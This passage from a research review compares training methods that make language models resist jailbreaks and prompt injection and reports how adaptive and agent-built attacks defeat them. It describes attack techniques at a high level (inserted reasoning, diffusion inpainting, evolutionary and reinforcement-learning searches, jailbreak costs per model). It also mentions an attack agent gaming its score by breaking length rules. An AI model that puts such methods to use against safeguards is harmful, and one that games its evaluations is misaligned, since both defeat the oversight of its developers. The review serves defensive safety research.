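Shah and colleagues also tested both methods against an attack that neither had been trained on. They took a chain of thought in which the undefended model had decided to comply and inserted it into the defended models as if it were their own. The BCT models often went on to give the harmful answer, while the ACT models still refused. BCT trains on the whole chain of thought, so its refusals may come to depend on the reasoning before them. ACT instead targets about six tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the beginning of the reply, just before the reasoning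 starts.

Irpan and colleagues turned off Gemini's reasoning, which may explain why they found BCT stronger. The better target for consistency training seems to depend on whether the model reasons before it answers.

In a third study, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects. They trained five open models and tested them on three held-out sets. The attack success rate, averaged over all models and sets, was 27% before BCT and 28% after it. A new variant that matches the model's attention (how much each token draws on earlier ones) lowered the average to 23%, but it raised the rate on Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything, from about 4% to 25%. Too little data or training could explain the weak result for BCT, since they had only 65 to 175 suitable harmful requests per model and trained a small set of added weights.

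Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one problem helps with another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks lowered their measure of vulnerability to prefilled answers from 52% to 34%. This may not be transfer to an unseen family of attacks, because the measure subtracts the rate at which the model complies without a prefilled answer, so a model that complied with more plain harmful requests could score better. Consistency training can carry over to new situations and still make a model less safe. Another version of Gemma, trained to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers, improved on this measure to 40%, but its jailbreak rate rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

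### Ranking the sources of instructions

Prompt injection calls for a different objective, because the model should usually ignore the planted instruction and complete the user's task rather than refuse. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a typical language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

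The original instruction-hierarchy method had three levels of privilege. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it used synthetic examples of conflicts to train GPT-3.5, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The 2026 method has five levels and makes the loss depend on the severity of a violation. For example, letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules counts as more severe than a conflict between two low levels.

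*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat logs teach models to rank instructions by source, because the models in those logs almost always obey the system prompt. A model trained on an instruction hierarchy may therefore have learned some of this ranking from ordinary conversations. To measure what the hierarchy objective adds, developers would need to compare it with an equal amount of ordinary training on the same kinds of conversation.

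### Preferring the legitimate instruction

*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to prompt injection as a preference between two responses. Each training example has an input $x$ that contains an injection, a response $y_w$ that carries out the user's instruction, and a response $y_l$ that follows the injection. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a review that contains an instruction to print a certain word, $y_w$ is the summary and $y_l$ is the word. Developers can generate such examples automatically from existing instruction data, because the right response is always the one that carries out the user's instruction. Jailbreaks have no equally simple rule, since someone has to decide which requests are harmful.

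SecAlign then trains with DPO, whose loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the right response and halves that of the wrong one, the bracket equals $\log 4$ and the loss falls to about 0.22. If training doubles both probabilities, the loss stays at 0.69. The loss for ordinary fine-tuning on $y_w$ would fall in that second case, even though the injection had become more likely to succeed.

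This difference seems to matter for unseen attacks. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) compares SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier defense that fine-tunes on the right responses alone. Both reduced the success of handwritten injections to nearly zero, but SecAlign also did so for injections optimized with GCG. According to Shah and colleagues, SecAlign's training data contains only simple injections. Most are undisguised instructions, and the rest add a forged reply. GCG's optimized strings are quite different, so the result is evidence that the defense transfers to an unseen family of attacks. This evidence doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defense, and *May I have your Attention?* also describes attacks designed to break such defenses.

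Against simpler attacks, training data alone may be enough. Shah and colleagues trained their five reasoning models on 500 SecAlign-style injections using BCT, which they call the ordinary fine-tuning counterpart of SecAlign. On three of the models, both BCT and ACT brought attack success close to zero on test sets with other injection templates. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, attack success on one of these sets was 4.4% with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. Neither method fully protected Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The choice of objective probably matters more against optimized injections than against new handwritten ones.

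### Reasoning about a written policy

Deliberative alignment, developed at OpenAI, trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Developers fine-tune the model on reasoning that applies the rules, then use reinforcement learning in which a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers. Training therefore penalizes answers that break the rules, and these can include needless refusals. The method needs a broad set of prompts and many examples of reasoning, but not an example of every attack.

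One rule can cover requests that look nothing like the training examples. For example, a rule against helping with a weapon applies whatever tense or language the request uses. But the model still has to apply the rule correctly, and the o1 models often failed when Andriushchenko and Flammarion put harmful requests in the past tense.

Longer reasoning can also weaken a refusal. Shah and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models recognized a request as harmful but then reasoned that it was harmless. They also cite attacks that make refusal less likely by prolonging the reasoning. They conclude that the bet on more deliberation is "not fully paying out." Their own test with inserted reasoning points to a related risk. BCT is not policy training, but if a refusal depends on the reasoning before it, an attacker who can change the reasoning may also change the answer.

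Follow-up work has tried to make safety reasoning more reliable. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior to the underlying base model and uses that finding to make reasoning models safer at run time. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, safe answers that explicitly reasoned about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384 prefilled attacks, but 44.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

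It is hard to say how much of any gain from policy training comes from the objective. The method adds new prompts, worked examples of reasoning and extra computation before each answer, and any of these could make a model more robust. Training a second model on the same prompts and final answers, but without the policy reasoning, would help separate the effects of these additions.

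## What do experiments that compare both routes show?

Researchers have trained the same models with broader data, with a changed objective, and with both. Combining the two did best by a wide margin on the researchers' own test suites. But much of the protection from broader data was against attacks made in nearly the same way as that data. Training with continuous perturbations protected models against suffixes and random alterations that were absent from training, but much less against fluent rewritings.

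### Writing prompts backward from answers

Hu and colleagues call their method distributional adversarial training (DAT). It gets its prompts from a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps. The model learns the joint probability of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, so it can also work backward from an answer:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(y)}$$

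The answer stays fixed while the model fills in the text before it, a technique called inpainting. For the answer "The capital of France is Paris," the model might write a direct question, a line from a quiz or a pupil's request for homework help.

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, introduced inpainting as an attack. If one generated prompt works with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent prompts works is

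$$1 - (1-\alpha)^N$$

If each prompt independently succeeds with probability $\alpha = 0.001$, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 1,000 prompts and 86% for 2,000. Lüdke and colleagues used 2,000 prompts per request and succeeded on 98% of requests to a Llama-3 8B model with latent adversarial training and on 100% of requests to one with circuit breakers. They generated the prompts without access to either model. With 100 prompts per request, the attack succeeded on 53% of requests to ChatGPT-5.

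DAT uses the same technique for defense:

1. Take harmful answers to 100 requests from HarmBench's training set.
2. Have LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, write 1,000 prompts for each answer.
3. Try the prompts on the model to be defended and keep the 16 per answer that draw the most harmful replies, for a total of 1,600.
4. Apply continuous adversarial training (CAT) to these prompts instead of to plain requests.

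With $r$ for a refusal, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x \sim p^{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_\delta\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues set practically no limit on the size of $\delta$ and instead stop the search after 20 steps on Llama-3 8B. The expectation comes from data coverage and the maximum from objective design, so researchers can remove either one to see what the other contributes.

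### Each route alone leaves one large gap

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N (1,000 random variations), inpainting (a set of 1,024 generated prompts) and the plain request sampled 1,000 times. An attack counted as successful if any attempt drew a reply that the judge scored above 0.5 for harmfulness. These are the best-of-all rates for Llama-3 8B:

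| | Without generated prompts | With generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without continuous perturbations | 100% | 88% |
| With continuous perturbations | 88% | 36% |

Each route alone lowers the rate by 12 points, while the two together lower it by 64. The results for each attack explain why:

| Training of Llama-3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Inpainting | Best-of-all | XSTest answered |
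|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
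| MixAT with GCG examples | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |

CAT stopped almost all attacks except inpainting. The generated prompts alone helped mostly against inpainting and left the Best-of-N rate at 88%. The best-of-all rate therefore hardly falls until a defense works against both inpainting and Best-of-N.

The two-by-two comparison is not perfectly controlled. Its top left cell is the original model rather than one trained to refuse the same plain requests without perturbations, so some of CAT's improvement may come from extra refusal training. The settings also varied, and on Llama, DAT used half of CAT's learning rate and batch size and gave more weight to ordinary conversations.

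On Qwen2.5 14B, the best-of-all rate was 100% for the original model, 93% with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Hu and colleagues did not report results for a Qwen model trained only on generated prompts.

CAT and DAT both made the models refuse more harmless requests. On Llama, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% with either method, so DAT's lower attack success rate there didn't come with more refusals than CAT's on this test. On Qwen, the share fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with CAT and 46.4% with DAT. Qwen's score on an easy science exam also fell by 4.6 points with DAT, compared with less than one point with CAT. Circuit breakers scored much better on XSTest, but their training included it.

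### More samples and better samples

If broader data helps because it represents real prompts better, more samples should lower the attack success rate. Hu and colleagues varied the number of generated prompts per answer from 1 to 16, and inpainting's success on Llama fell from 54% to 22%. The share of XSTest prompts answered stayed at about 40%. (The main DAT model answered more of them and had a higher inpainting rate, 32%.)

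The quality of the samples mattered as much as their number. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per answer stopped inpainting on 78% of requests, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective, with equal compliance on harmless requests. Training on just one effective prompt per answer stopped it on 46%, which was still better than using 16 ineffective ones. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from simply adding more data. A prompt that fails even on an undefended model may barely express a harmful request, so training on it adds little.

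Both tests used inpainting to measure robustness. They therefore show that a model learns a generator's prompts better from more and better examples, but not that it learns to resist other attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, points out that developers usually filter harmful content out of pretraining data, which could make a diffusion model unreliable as a generator of prompts for harmful answers.

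### Removing the attack that resembles the training data

Inpainting is not an unseen family for DAT, because the test prompts come from the same technique as the training prompts. LLaDA-8B is also the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list. The harmful requests came from different test sets, so the models didn't simply memorize prompts. But the strict definition of an unseen family excludes any output of the training generator.

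The inpainting attack was new to the other methods, and it succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests on Llama. This is strong evidence that changing the objective alone doesn't protect a model against every kind of natural-sounding prompt. But it would be unfair to credit DAT with generalization for resisting it, because inpainting wasn't new to DAT.

A fairer comparison drops inpainting for every method. It also drops plain requests, which are not a new family for models trained to refuse them. The published figures give only each attack's success rate $r_a$, not which requests it broke, but these are enough to bound the best-of-all rate for the attacks that remain:

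$$\max_a r_a \;\le\; \text{best-of-all} \;\le\; \sum_a r_a$$

The lower bound applies if the attacks break the same requests and the upper bound if they never overlap. The rate also can't exceed the one for the full suite. For GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N together, this gives:

| Training | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| Generated prompts only | 88% | – |
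| DAT (both) | 8–16% | 5–7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15–24% | – |
| Circuit breakers | 56–68% | – |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 4–9% | 5–7% |

On Llama, DAT's 52-point lead over CAT shrinks to between 0 and 9 points. On Qwen, DAT still leads by at least 7 points, but it also answered fewer harmless requests there and trained with twice as many search steps. Generated prompts may therefore help against unseen families, but probably by much less than the headline figures.

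The continuous perturbations still have an effect after this correction. Among the Llama models trained on generated prompts, adding the perturbations lowered the rate from 88% to at most 16%, mostly by stopping Best-of-N. It also lowered compliance on XSTest by a further 7 points.

MixAT has the lowest range on Llama, but the version tested here was trained on GCG suffixes and on paraphrases, which resemble PAIR's rewritings. Only Best-of-N was clearly different from the attacks in its training data. On Llama, Best-of-N succeeded on 2% of requests to MixAT and none to DAT, and on Qwen these results were reversed.

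Even these three attacks may not be strictly unseen, because Hu and colleagues used proxy tests of robustness to choose which models to evaluate fully. They also cite past-tense and translated requests as motivation for their method, but they tested neither. PAIR adapts its prompts to the model's replies, but they did not redesign any of the attacks to exploit DAT.

### A second test without inpainting

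*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DAT on seven attacks, none of them inpainting. Two of the attacks, translation and CodeChameleon (which disguises a request as an encrypted programming task), are very different from the usual adversarial suffixes. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies across all seven attacks, scored from 0 to 100 (not an attack success rate), followed by the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused. Deep-Refusal is a relative of ReFAT that removes refusal directions at randomly chosen layers and tokens.

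| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 / 5.6% | 15.7 / 10.0% | 50.8 / 1.2% |
| Targeted latent training | 10.2 / 21.5% | 6.6 / 38.4% | 12.7 / 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7% | 7.2 / 29.9% | 12.1 / 3.6% |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 / 18.1% | 6.7 / 32.3% | 11.9 / 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4% | 6.3 / 27.4% | 10.9 / 3.3% |
| Target-free latent training | 4.1 / 12.5% | 4.2 / 19.5% | 5.3 / 4.2% |

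DAT was slightly more robust than the three older latent methods on every model, and it over-refused less. This fits the recomputed figures, in which generated prompts gave a modest advantage. Chen and colleagues did not include CAT, so we can't tell from this result how much of DAT's advantage came from the prompts.

None of the older methods reduced CodeChameleon's score much. On DAT models it was 19 to 21, compared with 22 to 26 on the original models. Chen and colleagues' method reduced it to between 6 and 9 without training on coded prompts. The method searches for a set of perturbations at once, in an early layer, and measures the average shift that each causes in a later layer. With these shifts as the columns of a matrix $C$, the search maximizes the nuclear norm $\|C\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Two shifts of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles,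 but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if they point in the same direction, so the search favors perturbations with strong and different effects. Some of the directions it found made the model answer in code, in other languages or while playing a role.

In a separate experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat training with one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer. Variety can evidently come from the inner search as well as from the prompts. The researchers who ran this comparison also invented the new method, so they had more reason to tune it than to tune the competing methods.

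Developers can also change how much each existing example counts. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) do this by giving harder examples more weight in continuous adversarial training. Reweighting makes better use of a training set but can't add kinds of prompts that the set lacks.

### MixAT and the value of paraphrases

*MixAT* made a similar comparison with a different source of data. A language model paraphrases each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to emotion or expertise. In about half of the training batches, continuous perturbations start from these paraphrases, and in the rest they start from plain requests. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, the perturbed paraphrases form the set

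$$\{x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}$$

The search for a damaging perturbation thus often begins at a prompt that is already an attack. Each model faced plain requests and six attacks, on 40 requests from HarmBench. The best-of-all rates again favor the combination:

| Model | Original | Perturbations only | Paraphrases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
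| Llama-3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Three of the six attacks, however, are paraphrases of the kind used in training, PAIR and TAP. All three have a language model reword the request, so PAIR and TAP belong to the same family as the training data, although they work differently in detail. The remaining three are GCG, AutoDAN and jailbreaks written by people. Applying the same bounds to those three gives a very different picture:

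| Model | Perturbations only | Paraphrases only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 12.5% | 57.5–77.5% | 12.5–15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.5–12.5% | 52.5–70% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5–7.5% | 67.5–70% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

Adding continuous perturbations to paraphrases lowered the success rate of these attacks by at least 30 points on every model, while adding paraphrases to perturbations made no consistent difference. In DAT, perturbations also did more than added data against attacks unlike the training prompts.

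Adding paraphrases still helped. PAIR succeeded on 55% to 72.5% of requests to models trained with perturbations alone, but on at most 7.5% with both perturbations and paraphrases. R2D2, CAT and circuit breakers have been persistently weak against attacks like PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request. Here, a modest amount of data from the same family nearly removed that weakness, as data coverage can do once a developer knows which family to cover.

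MixAT's robustness depends partly on its inner search, which generates new attacks against the model during training. When MixAT instead used attacks generated in advance on the original model, the best-of-all rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama. Perturbing the paraphrases also generally worked better than training on paraphrases and perturbed plain requests separately, although the reverse was true at one of the nine mixing ratios.

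With only 40 requests, chance had a large effect on the attack success rates. In three runs of five attacks on the same CAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of requests. Over-refusal also varied with the random seed used in training, with three MixAT-trained Zephyr models answering 63%, 74% and 88% of harmless XSTest prompts. The original Zephyr and Llama models answered about 98%, while the main MixAT versions answered 74% (Zephyr) and 40% (Llama).

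Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training lowered GCG's success rate on Llama from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long. The best-of-all rate for this version was 15% in *MixAT* and 77% when Hu and colleagues tested it with a new attack, inpainting. The requests and judges differed, and inpainting uses far more attempts than most attacks, but this one attack still undid most of the apparent robustness.

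The attacks in *MixAT* were partly adaptive. GCG, PAIR and TAP searched for prompts that worked on each defended model, but nobody designed an attack specifically to defeat the MixAT defense. *MixAT* acknowledges that adversarial training remains vulnerable to attackers who devise new strategies.

### AttentionSwitch with and without attack examples

A model can also learn to resist attacks from plain harmful requests alone, if training acts in a suitable place. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave the model's weights unchanged and train small controls on 20% of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Each control multiplies a head's output by

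$$\alpha = e^{(\log 5)\tanh(s)}$$

where $s$ is a learned score that depends on the head's current input. If $s$ is 0, the output stays the same. Large negative scores shrink it to about a fifth, and large positive ones make it about five times as strong. The controls act only while the model reads the prompt. Training also learns which heads to control, but the loss is the ordinary one for producing refusals to harmful requests and the original answers to harmless ones.

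Obidov and colleagues trained the controls on 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. They changed only the kind of harmful example, which makes the experiment an unusually direct test of coverage. They averaged the results over five models and nine types of test prompt, including plain harmful requests.

| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
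| None (original models) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| GCG suffixes | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Equal mix of all three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on three kinds of prompt instead of one made almost no difference. DeepSeek 7B even did worse on human-written jailbreaks, rejecting 73% of them after training on the mix, compared with 93% after training on plain requests alone. Increasing the mix from 30 to 120 examples raised the rejection rate for harmful prompts to 99.0%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones to 13.0%.

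The table makes the defense look somewhat better than it is, because the original models already rejected 71% of the harmful prompts. It also doesn't show that the attention controls made coverage matter so little, because Obidov and colleagues didn't repeat the test with ordinary fine-tuning, which might also have generalized from plain requests. They did fine-tune the models on the 30-example mix. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but gave helpful answers to only 25% of ordinary requests, compared with 98% for AttentionSwitch. Fine-tuning also reduced several models' MMLU scores to about the level of guessing, so a gentler version might have compared better with AttentionSwitch.

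The test set also has limited variety, because five of its nine types of prompt come from attacks that search for token sequences much as GCG does. Obidov and colleagues describe these five attacks and PAIR as unseen by the version trained on the mix, but only PAIR comes from a clearly different family. The version trained on plain requests was not trained on suffixes or human-written jailbreaks, but the researchers tuned the method's settings on both. Under the strict definition, PAIR is therefore the only unseen family for every version. AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests rejected 94% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 49% for the original models.

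That 94% is for prompts apparently prepared against the original models. Obidov and colleagues also reran GCG and PAIR against models defended by AttentionSwitch, again trained on plain requests. Average rejection rates over the five models were:

| Attack | Original models | Defended, prompts prepared in advance | Defended, attack rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

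The PAIR attack's success rate roughly tripled, from 6% to 18%, when the attack could respond to the defended model. On Llama-3.1 8B, the defense appeared to raise the rejection rate for PAIR from 71% to 98%, but the rate rose only to 78% when the attack ran again. Most of the apparent protection on that model came from testing it with prompts written for a different model.

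## What happens when attackers adapt to the defense?

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from static attacks that predate the defense, or from general-purpose searches that ignore how the defense works. An adaptive attacker designs an attack for the specific defense, looks at how the system responds, and tries again. Most published defenses have failed against such attackers, both those that rely on attack data and those that change the objective. The best-protected commercial systems have become much harder to break, but they combine several kinds of protection, so their record doesn't show which route works better.

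### Why a low static rate is weak evidence

A static test shows how a model responds to prompts written to beat other models. If the prompts fail, the defense may have stopped that kind of attack or only those particular prompts. For example, PAIR's success rate against AttentionSwitch roughly tripled when the attack could adapt to the defended model.

Research on image classifiers has a long history of such mistakes. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a defense published at a leading security conference. The classifier was right on about 92% of ordinary images. When he ran the attack supplied with the defense, accuracy rose to 100% on a sample of images, although an attack should lower it. The defense had only sent the attack in the wrong direction, and when he changed one character of the code to reverse the search,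 accuracy fell to about 5%.

Carlini expects language models to be harder to evaluate than image models. He can check an image defense in about two days because gradient descent is essentially the only attack he needs, but he doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. He concedes that text may be easier to defend because it has far fewer possible inputs than images do.

Persistence also helps an attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. A defense that stops 99% of attempts may therefore only delay someone who can keep trying.

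The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of harmful requests and never fails on the rest. Its single-attempt failure rate is also 1%, but repeating a request 100 times achieves no more than asking once. Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because each failed attempt helps them choose the next one.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

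Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that they tuned to each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations. All their attacks repeat the same cycle: propose some candidates, score them, select the best and use these to propose more. They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient search, as in GCG. They found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defense.
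- Reinforcement learning. An attacker model without safety training makes five attempts per session, seeing the reply and a score after each. Training then updates its weights to favor what worked.
- Evolutionary search. A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, and a program keeps a varied pool of the best ones. Each search could query the defended system up to 800 times.
- Human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

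The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against two defenses that add instructions or markers to the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. Three of four filters that look for malicious inputs failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving its goal.

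Attackers can do considerably better when they know how a defense works. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether the model still tries to take the same actions. Against one model with MELON, evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew its design.

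People did even better than the evolutionary search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. Much of this advantage came from pooling the results of different people. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the search.

Individual attempts rarely worked in the competition. For example, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with MELON. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success. But the competition's rates are a poor measure of how much a defense helps, because participants differed in skill and the prizes for short prompts encouraged people to keep submitting new versions of attacks that already worked. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with a filter called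 PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, though the filter probably didn't make the model weaker.

### Did either route hold up better?

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign together as defenses trained against existing attacks, but a comparison of data coverage and objective design needs to separate them. StruQ relies mainly on data coverage, while circuit breakers and Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, change the training objective.

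Adaptive attacks defeated both data-coverage and objective-design defenses. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past StruQ in every case tested and past circuit breakers on 100% of HarmBench requests, adding to the earlier re-evaluations of circuit breakers. Evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, whose reported attack success rate was 2% for static attacks.

These three figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Some of the prompt-injection results are easier to compare because Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, which Nasr and colleagues also tested with other defenses. In the table, the third column of figures is the median number of queries before the first successful attack, excluding scenarios where the search failed. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

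| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| with trusted text marked (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| with PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B with PIGuard | 0% | 64% | 93 | 38% |

Meta SecAlign removed almost none of the danger against the adaptive search, though it seemed to remove most of it against the static attack. It did make the adaptive attacker work more than twice as long, without making the model less useful. PIGuard stopped more attacks but also caused nearly half the ordinary tasks to fail. Adding PIGuard to Meta SecAlign didn't lower the adaptive success rate below that of PIGuard alone, though it doubled the number of queries.

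The study left out continuous and latent adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues argue from research on images that adversarial training gives real robustness only when attacks are optimized during training, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Both methods optimize attacks during training, so they might have done better than the 12 defenses. However, inpainting succeeded on nearly every request to a Llama-3 model with latent adversarial training, which is a reason to doubt that.

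The best evidence directly comparing objectives under adaptive attack is still Shah and colleagues' finding that ACT held up better than BCT on most models. The choice of objective can therefore matter against an adaptive attacker, even though the best-known changes to the objective failed.

### AI agents that improve the attacks

Designing an attack for a particular defense used to take an expert, but AI agents can now do some of this work. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results. The agents wrote new algorithms, tested them and revised them in a loop. These algorithms belong to the same family as GCG and need access to the target model's weights.

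The agents developed their algorithms on three small models, with the goal of making each model output random tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta SecAlign 70B, which the agents had not used during development. The best one succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after automatic tuning. The injection only had to make the model print one word, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could control more complex actions equally well.

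This result weakens some of the evidence for objective design. SecAlign's resistance to GCG had looked like robustness transferring to a family of attacks not seen in training. Meta SecAlign is a different model, but it failed against a better search in the same family, which suggests that low success rates for GCG can come from a weak search and that evaluation, like training, can miss the worst attacks.

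Most of the agents' progress came from combining known methods and tuning the settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. In one run, an agent stopped finding real improvements and began to game its score, for instance by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. *Claudini* nevertheless proposes that every new defense should, at a minimum, have to survive automated attacks of this kind. That requirement would be reasonable for models with public weights, but it would be a weaker test of resistance to fluent rewritings and long conversations, which these algorithms don't produce.

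### Pricing a jailbreak

Attackers usually can't see the weights of the most capable commercial models, and developers can add protections outside the model. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared such systems for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They tested the models through the developers' public interfaces, in several steps:

1. They collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, such as ways to frame, disguise or follow up a request.
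2. They combined these into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500.
3. They tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests went on to a second round with 24 others, and the survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain.
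4. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert choice | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24. The technical report also estimates that an attacker would spend $206 to find and confirm a single jailbreak there. The models ranked in the same order under every calculation that Timm and colleagues tried.

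The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound. If a share $q$ of the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random combinations would be $(1-q)^{1000}$, which is below 5% when $q$ is more than about 0.3%. Finding none therefore suggests that fewer than three in 1,000 combinations would work, and a search at that rate would cost roughly $14,000. The bound covers only combinations of these 67 building blocks.

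The automatic judges probably made every system look somewhat safer than it was. In a check of 600 replies, they missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. The miss rate in biology was 33%, which may help explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak even for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judge errors probably don't explain the results for the two strongest models, because people found no successful jailbreaks in 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models.

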